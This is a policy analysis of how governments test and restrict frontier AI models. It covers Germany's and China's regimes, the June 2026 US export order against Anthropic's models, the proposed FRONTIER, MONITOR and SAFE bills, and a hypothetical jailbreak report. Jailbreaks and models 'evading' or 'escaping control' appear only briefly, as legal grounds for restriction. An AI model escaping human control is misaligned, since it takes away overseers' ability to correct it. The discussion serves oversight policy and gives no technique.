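Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026, four days before the US export order, to create an AI security institute modelled partly on Britain's. The institute began as a "virtual" body drawing on two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. By early August this initial body was operating, according to LawAI, but the government had not settled the institute's full remit, legal form or location.

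The institute is to advise the government rather than regulate. LawAI saw a problem with housing it temporarily in two authorities that have enforcement powers. If a developer showed the institute an unreleased model, the Network Agency might use the information to ask the Commission to investigate. LawAI therefore suggested that the institute give the two authorities general findings about AI risks but no confidential information about particular developers.

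China ties testing most closely to permission. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required providers of services to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for regulators to accept the filing before they launch a chatbot. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

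Chinese providers can assess their models themselves or hire someone else to do it. A 2024 technical standard called for them to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refused at least 95% of those it should refuse. The standard's first category of danger is content that violates "core socialist values". Political aims are therefore part of the test, and a good result is little evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

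### How allies reacted to the June order

When the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, many European politicians took it as proof that Washington could cut them off at will. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch". Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left both treated it as a warning about dependence on America. In Britain, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, described access decisions as quietly moving out of open politics.

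The European Commission was more diplomatic. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", according to Nieuws.nl's *Europa vormt geen veiligheidsrisico voor VS, zegt Eurocommissaris* (in Dutch). PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reported that she also raised the ban with the Trump administration and said Europe needed such models to find weaknesses in its technology supply chains.

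Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued that the order was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. By most accounts, US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. But they had no obvious legal power to ban Americans from using an American product. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than stopping it. Export controls were available immediately, and they distinguish between Americans and foreigners by design. In the 1990s, the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

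Christakis objected that the order excluded a French expert protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He also rejected the claim that Europe was better off without the models, since its banks and hospitals could use them to find flaws before attackers did.

His argument about the motive for the 12 June order is persuasive, but the US government was less even-handed in restoring access. The Commerce Department first restored Mythos 5 to a list of US institutions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the model in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The White House request that same month put American systems ahead of allied testers as a matter of policy. Allies can therefore expect to wait longer than Americans for the most capable models, though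 none of this shows that the June order was aimed at Europe.

### Separation and pressure

Separating testing from decisions prevents some kinds of influence. A company cannot get a rival's model banned by taking an alarming result to AISI, because AISI has no power to ban models. A British minister who wanted to restrict a model would need another legal basis and could not present the restriction as AISI's decision. Separation does not protect the tester's budget, freedom to publish or access to models. The White House, for example, interrupted AISI's access without disputing any of its findings.

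AISI's record is also weak evidence that a separate tester can withstand heavy lobbying. Developers have had little reason to pressure a body that cannot delay their products, and the most serious known pressure on its work came from a foreign government. If Parliament let a new regulator stop releases based on AISI's evidence, each score could be worth a lot of money. Developers might also share less with AISI, for the reason LawAI gave about Germany.

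The EU could provide a better test, because the Commission has power over releases and must explain how it uses it. So far it has only asked questions, so nobody knows whether its procedure would withstand a threat of American tariffs. The procedure could also be too slow in an emergency. After a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, the Commission could quickly ask for a withdrawal, but if the developer refused, it would have to hear the company's case before imposing a fine, whereas Commerce shut down Fable in an evening. The European procedure would give the developer a better chance to show that the alarm was mistaken, but if the flaw was real, attackers would have more time to use it.

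## Rules proposed to limit political influence

The United States, unlike the EU, has no written procedure for restricting an AI model, and its officials have relied on export law, contract powers and phone calls. Several bills in Congress would replace some of these methods with fixed rules, for example by narrowing the grounds for restricting a model or by making an order expire unless officials can justify it again.

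### The bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the bills by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a House bill on NSA reviews and a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

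| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July bill in the House; revised version published in November | The commerce secretary | A written finding; licensed outside evaluators can refer dangers |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | The government, by refusing approval | Reviews by independent verification organisations |
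| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The commerce secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House on 10 November | The NSA, through its recommendations | The NSA's review and the developer's own information |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with lawmakers | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Reports from registered outside evaluators |

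The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). That requirement would have made no difference in June, because Anthropic could already switch Fable off within hours. It also does not settle who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, for how long, or how it could be appealed.

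Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revision would let states go beyond the federal rules and would add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December, so the SAFE draft was the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer.

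Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. A law that limits his officials' discretion will therefore need his signature or many Republican votes.

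### A legal standard for restriction

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

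A secretary could not meet this standard by showing that a company was hostile to the president or slow to return a call. Amazon's finding about Fable probably would not have met it either, because it concerned fairly simple flaws. But officials could have argued that the same jailbreak would help criminals attack a power grid. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and does not say how likely such an attack must be.

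The bill also does not settle whether it matters that a rival's model gives the same help, a question at the centre of the June dispute. It excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic could not have used this exclusion by pointing to GPT-5.5, which is itself a foundation model. It would have had to argue that help from a rival product on open sale is already "publicly available". A developer could also challenge unequal treatment in court, because judges expect an agency to explain why it treated similar cases differently.

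The SAFE draft contains binding federal safety standards for ordinary launches, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, and would let the secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues said would formalise what the administration already does. Published standards for routine approvals would address cases like the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, which no official presented as an emergency.

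### An independent finding of fact

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This would give the secretary evidence from a source other than a competitor.

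But the secretary could also act without such a referral. In the July text, a final order requires a technical assessment only if the secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", so a secretary who published none would avoid that duty. The secretary appoints the new under secretary for AI security and must consult that official, but may ignore the advice.

The SAFE draft relies on government evaluators, while the MONITOR Act, like FRONTIER, relies on outside organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic sponsor of the American AI Security Act, said outside testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to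 MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Those are good reasons to prefer government testers for classified work, but these testers would still be exposed to pressure from their superiors.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise for Executive Order 14409, in which the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards for frontier models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from developers because their contracts restrict outside work. But several of them depend on the Pentagon, which buys AI models and is still fighting Anthropic in court, so they would be less able to resist pressure from a defence secretary than from a company.

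The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria might include operating a power grid or maintaining widely used software. A regional bank could then see whether it qualified and ask why a similar bank had early access when it did not. Officials would still choose among qualified applicants, but they would find it harder to reward a friendly company that met none of the criteria.

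### Written reasons and time limits

Lutnick's June letter gave no reasons and applied "until further notice". Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, every emergency order would have to describe the source of the danger and state what would end the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to explain how. The secretary could also restrict certain users or uses instead of the whole model.

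The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary found in writing that there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on current facts.

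These limits would prevent an order from continuing by default, but a mistaken order could still keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to renew anything, compared with 18 days under the June order. The developer could apply for earlier release and would get an answer within 14 days. The secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders.

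Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Without a rule like this, an official in any system of prior approval can block a model by not answering.

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have to use the bill's strongest power without much of the testing system that should inform it.

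### Appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. But the secretary could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final determination, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

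The developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington only after a final order, unless it had a constitutional claim. It might therefore wait 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. Once it sued, the court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

Developers would gain more from a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop an official who tried another way. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover some informal requests, but a company that preferred to co-operate would have no reason to sue.

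Officials could get around the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this was separate from an imminent catastrophe. The clause also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that regulators could raise but not lower. If a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer operations, Commerce could still try to use export controls against it.

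### Amodei's call for a power to block models

Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein noted that Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic later put its proposals into a draft bill. The bill would let the government stop a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping control. The risk would have to meet the same minimums for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

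Requiring a judge's approval first is a stronger protection than allowing an appeal weeks later. Approval can be quick, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. But a judge hearing an emergency request may know little about jailbreaks and have only the government's evidence, so the protection would depend on giving the developer a chance to respond soon afterwards.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms. The government suspended its main product in June, and the company sold shares to the public in November, so another sudden shutdown would hurt its investors. The draft would also override certain state laws, including some in California, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

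Even so, a judge's approval would protect Anthropic's rivals equally. Amodei has since asked for rules that would also burden his own company. On 30 November he proposed embedded evaluators, mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted critics who thought his proposals did too little.

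### Records of private contacts

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section does not require a log of private contacts. Its closest provision gives the developer a right to see the information the secretary relied on. If an executive's call persuaded the secretary to act but the written case cited only a technical report, the developer might never learn of the call.

A log of outside contacts would follow the precedent of a 1993 executive order, which requires the White House office that reviews draft regulations to disclose publicly which outsiders contacted it, when and about which rule. A similar entry for Andy Jassy's call in June could have named Amazon, the Treasury secretary and Fable, and noted Amazon's investment in Anthropic, without describing the jailbreak.

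A log would be less useful for the president's own conversations. Congress would face constitutional objections if it tried to make a president record every call with an adviser, such as the one from David Sacks in May. Callers could also tell an official something important at a dinner instead of in the formal meeting. A log works best if officials must record any contact about a pending decision, wherever it takes place.

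### Oversight of classified decisions

The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to send each emergency order to four congressional committees within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. The secretary could put secret evidence in a classified annex. The four include the commerce and judiciary committees but not the intelligence committees, whose staff routinely handle classified evidence.

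This procedure would apply to orders, but not to the NSA's decisions about which models are covered frontier models. Congress could ask the NSA to report those decisions to the intelligence committees in the same way. Members could not tell the public what they learned, but they could question the director, compare how the NSA treated different companies, and withhold money.

The NSA's inspector general could also check a sample of past decisions against the classified threshold and report publicly how many followed the rules, without naming the models or the score. This check depends on the inspector's independence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general from other parts of the government, so the NSA's inspector may hesitate to embarrass the White House.

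### How drug approval has worked

American drug law has had a published standard of evidence since 1962. A company must show with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works. Scientists at the FDA review the results, and outside experts often discuss them in public. If the FDA refuses a drug, the company can ask for a hearing and later go to court. The system has kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and it gives companies a good idea of what they must prove.

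The law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug already on sale if it is an imminent hazard, and hold a hearing afterwards. Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave patients 90 days to change their treatment.

Politics still affected some decisions. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's commissioner, who had supported selling the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription to girls under 17. A federal judge found in April 2013 that the decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. The judge could compare the secretary's decision with a published standard and with the commissioner's public disagreement. But the correction took 16 months, and an AI company may replace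 its best model several times in that period.

Industry can also influence decisions made under a published standard. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and for failing to record some of their contacts. A log of those contacts would have made the relationship visible earlier.

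AI testers would find it harder than drug regulators to write a stable standard. The danger from a model that can hack depends on what attackers already have and how quickly defenders repair their software, while a drug's effect on the body does not change when a competitor releases another drug. Drug regulators can also publish their tests without making them useless, which AI testers may not be able to do.

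### How foreign investment review has worked

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, is closer to AI review because it uses secret evidence. It examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. It has 45 days to review a purchase and normally up to 45 more to investigate, and the president then has 15 days to decide. To block a purchase, the president must find credible evidence of a threat that other laws cannot adequately address, but courts cannot review that finding.

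This system gives companies deadlines, and the committee settles most cases without a presidential order. It often approves a deal on conditions, such as keeping foreign managers away from sensitive data. Conditional approval is a useful model for AI, where restricting certain users may address a danger with much less disruption than a shutdown.

President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The court did not claim the power to decide whether Obama was right about the risk. A similar rule could let an AI developer learn and answer much of the case against its model without revealing intelligence sources to it.

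But deadlines and a right to reply did not keep politics out of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. President Joe Biden publicly opposed the purchase in March 2024, an election year, long before the committee finished its work. The committee could not agree on the risk, and Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase that June, with conditions that gave the government a special share in the company. Those conditions may explain part of the reversal, but it is hard to believe that the security risk alone explains it.

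### A jailbreak report on a Friday afternoon

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary flaw-finding model, is now on sale. At 3 p.m. on a Friday, a cloud company tells the Commerce Department that a simple prompt gets past Heron's safeguards. Congress has passed a law that allows an emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but has added a contact log, an independent retest within five days and a 14-day expiry.

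Officials record the call and note that the cloud company sells a competing model. They ask for the prompts and results and send both to Heron's developer by 5 p.m. The developer tries a fix, but the jailbreak still works. That evening the secretary orders the developer to block hacking requests from unverified users. The order states the harm the secretary fears and the result that would end the restriction. A lawyer can still use Heron to draft a contract over the weekend, and a hospital's verified security team can use it to check software.

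On Saturday a laboratory that Congress approved in advance begins the retest. It tries the jailbreak on Heron and two rival models, using the same budget for each and realistic targets. On Wednesday it reports the results to the secretary, the developer and the congressional committees. If the rivals give the same help, the secretary must restrict them too, lift the order or explain why it applies only to Heron. If only Heron gives that help, the developer gets a hearing before the secretary can extend the order beyond the 14 days.

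An imperfect retest can still be useful. Suppose that 20 of every 100 such reports reveal a danger serious enough to meet the legal standard, and that the laboratory confirms 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. It would confirm 26 reports, of which 18 (about 69%) would be real dangers. Of the 74 reports it did not confirm, 2 (about 3%) would be real.

If each of the 80 false alarms led to a 45-day restriction, the restrictions would total 3,600 days. The total would fall to 472 days if officials lifted the order after five days when a retest did not reproduce the finding, and after 14 days in the other cases. But two dangerous models would also return to the market early. Officials who thought those two could cause a disaster might reasonably want a second test.

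Under this law, a secretary could still protect a friendly company by not signing an order. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because its emergency section requires reports to Congress on the orders the secretary issues but not on the warnings the secretary declines to act on. Reporting both would let the committees see whether one company's jailbreaks regularly led to orders while another's did not.

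### Objections to the proposals

Critics can object that procedural requirements delay restrictions and give attackers time. This is a strong argument against a long hearing before any restriction, but a weaker one against a hearing afterwards. Staffing is a harder problem, because, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned, a requirement for prior testing is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI cannot keep up, officials must either allow models to be released untested or delay their release, and both outcomes create new opportunities for lobbying.

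Companies could also capture the process. An evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income may hesitate to report a danger, even if the law forbids developers to pay for a particular result. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be independent of the industry and disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report on them each year. Hatheway objected to an earlier White House plan because it let the companies under review help design the review. Having government staff run the tests would reduce the risk of capture by companies but make it easier for a president to influence the results.

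The risk of leaks is a more serious objection in hacking cases than in drug approval, because criminals can use a leaked jailbreak immediately. Every extra evaluator, lawyer or committee member who sees it adds some risk. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", and that clause has no express exception for intelligence sources. A secretary might respond by leaving the best evidence out of the case. A court or Congress could reduce this problem by letting cleared lawyers see secret evidence and giving the company an unclassified summary, though the company would find it harder to answer a claim it could not fully read.

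The argument that voters elected the president to make such decisions also applies to these proposals, but it is weaker here. Elected members of Congress would set the legal standard, and under the FRONTIER Act a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss would make the decision. The president's power to dismiss the secretary also limits the protection the bill offers, because a secretary could lose the job for refusing to restrict a rival of the president's friends or to spare the friends themselves.
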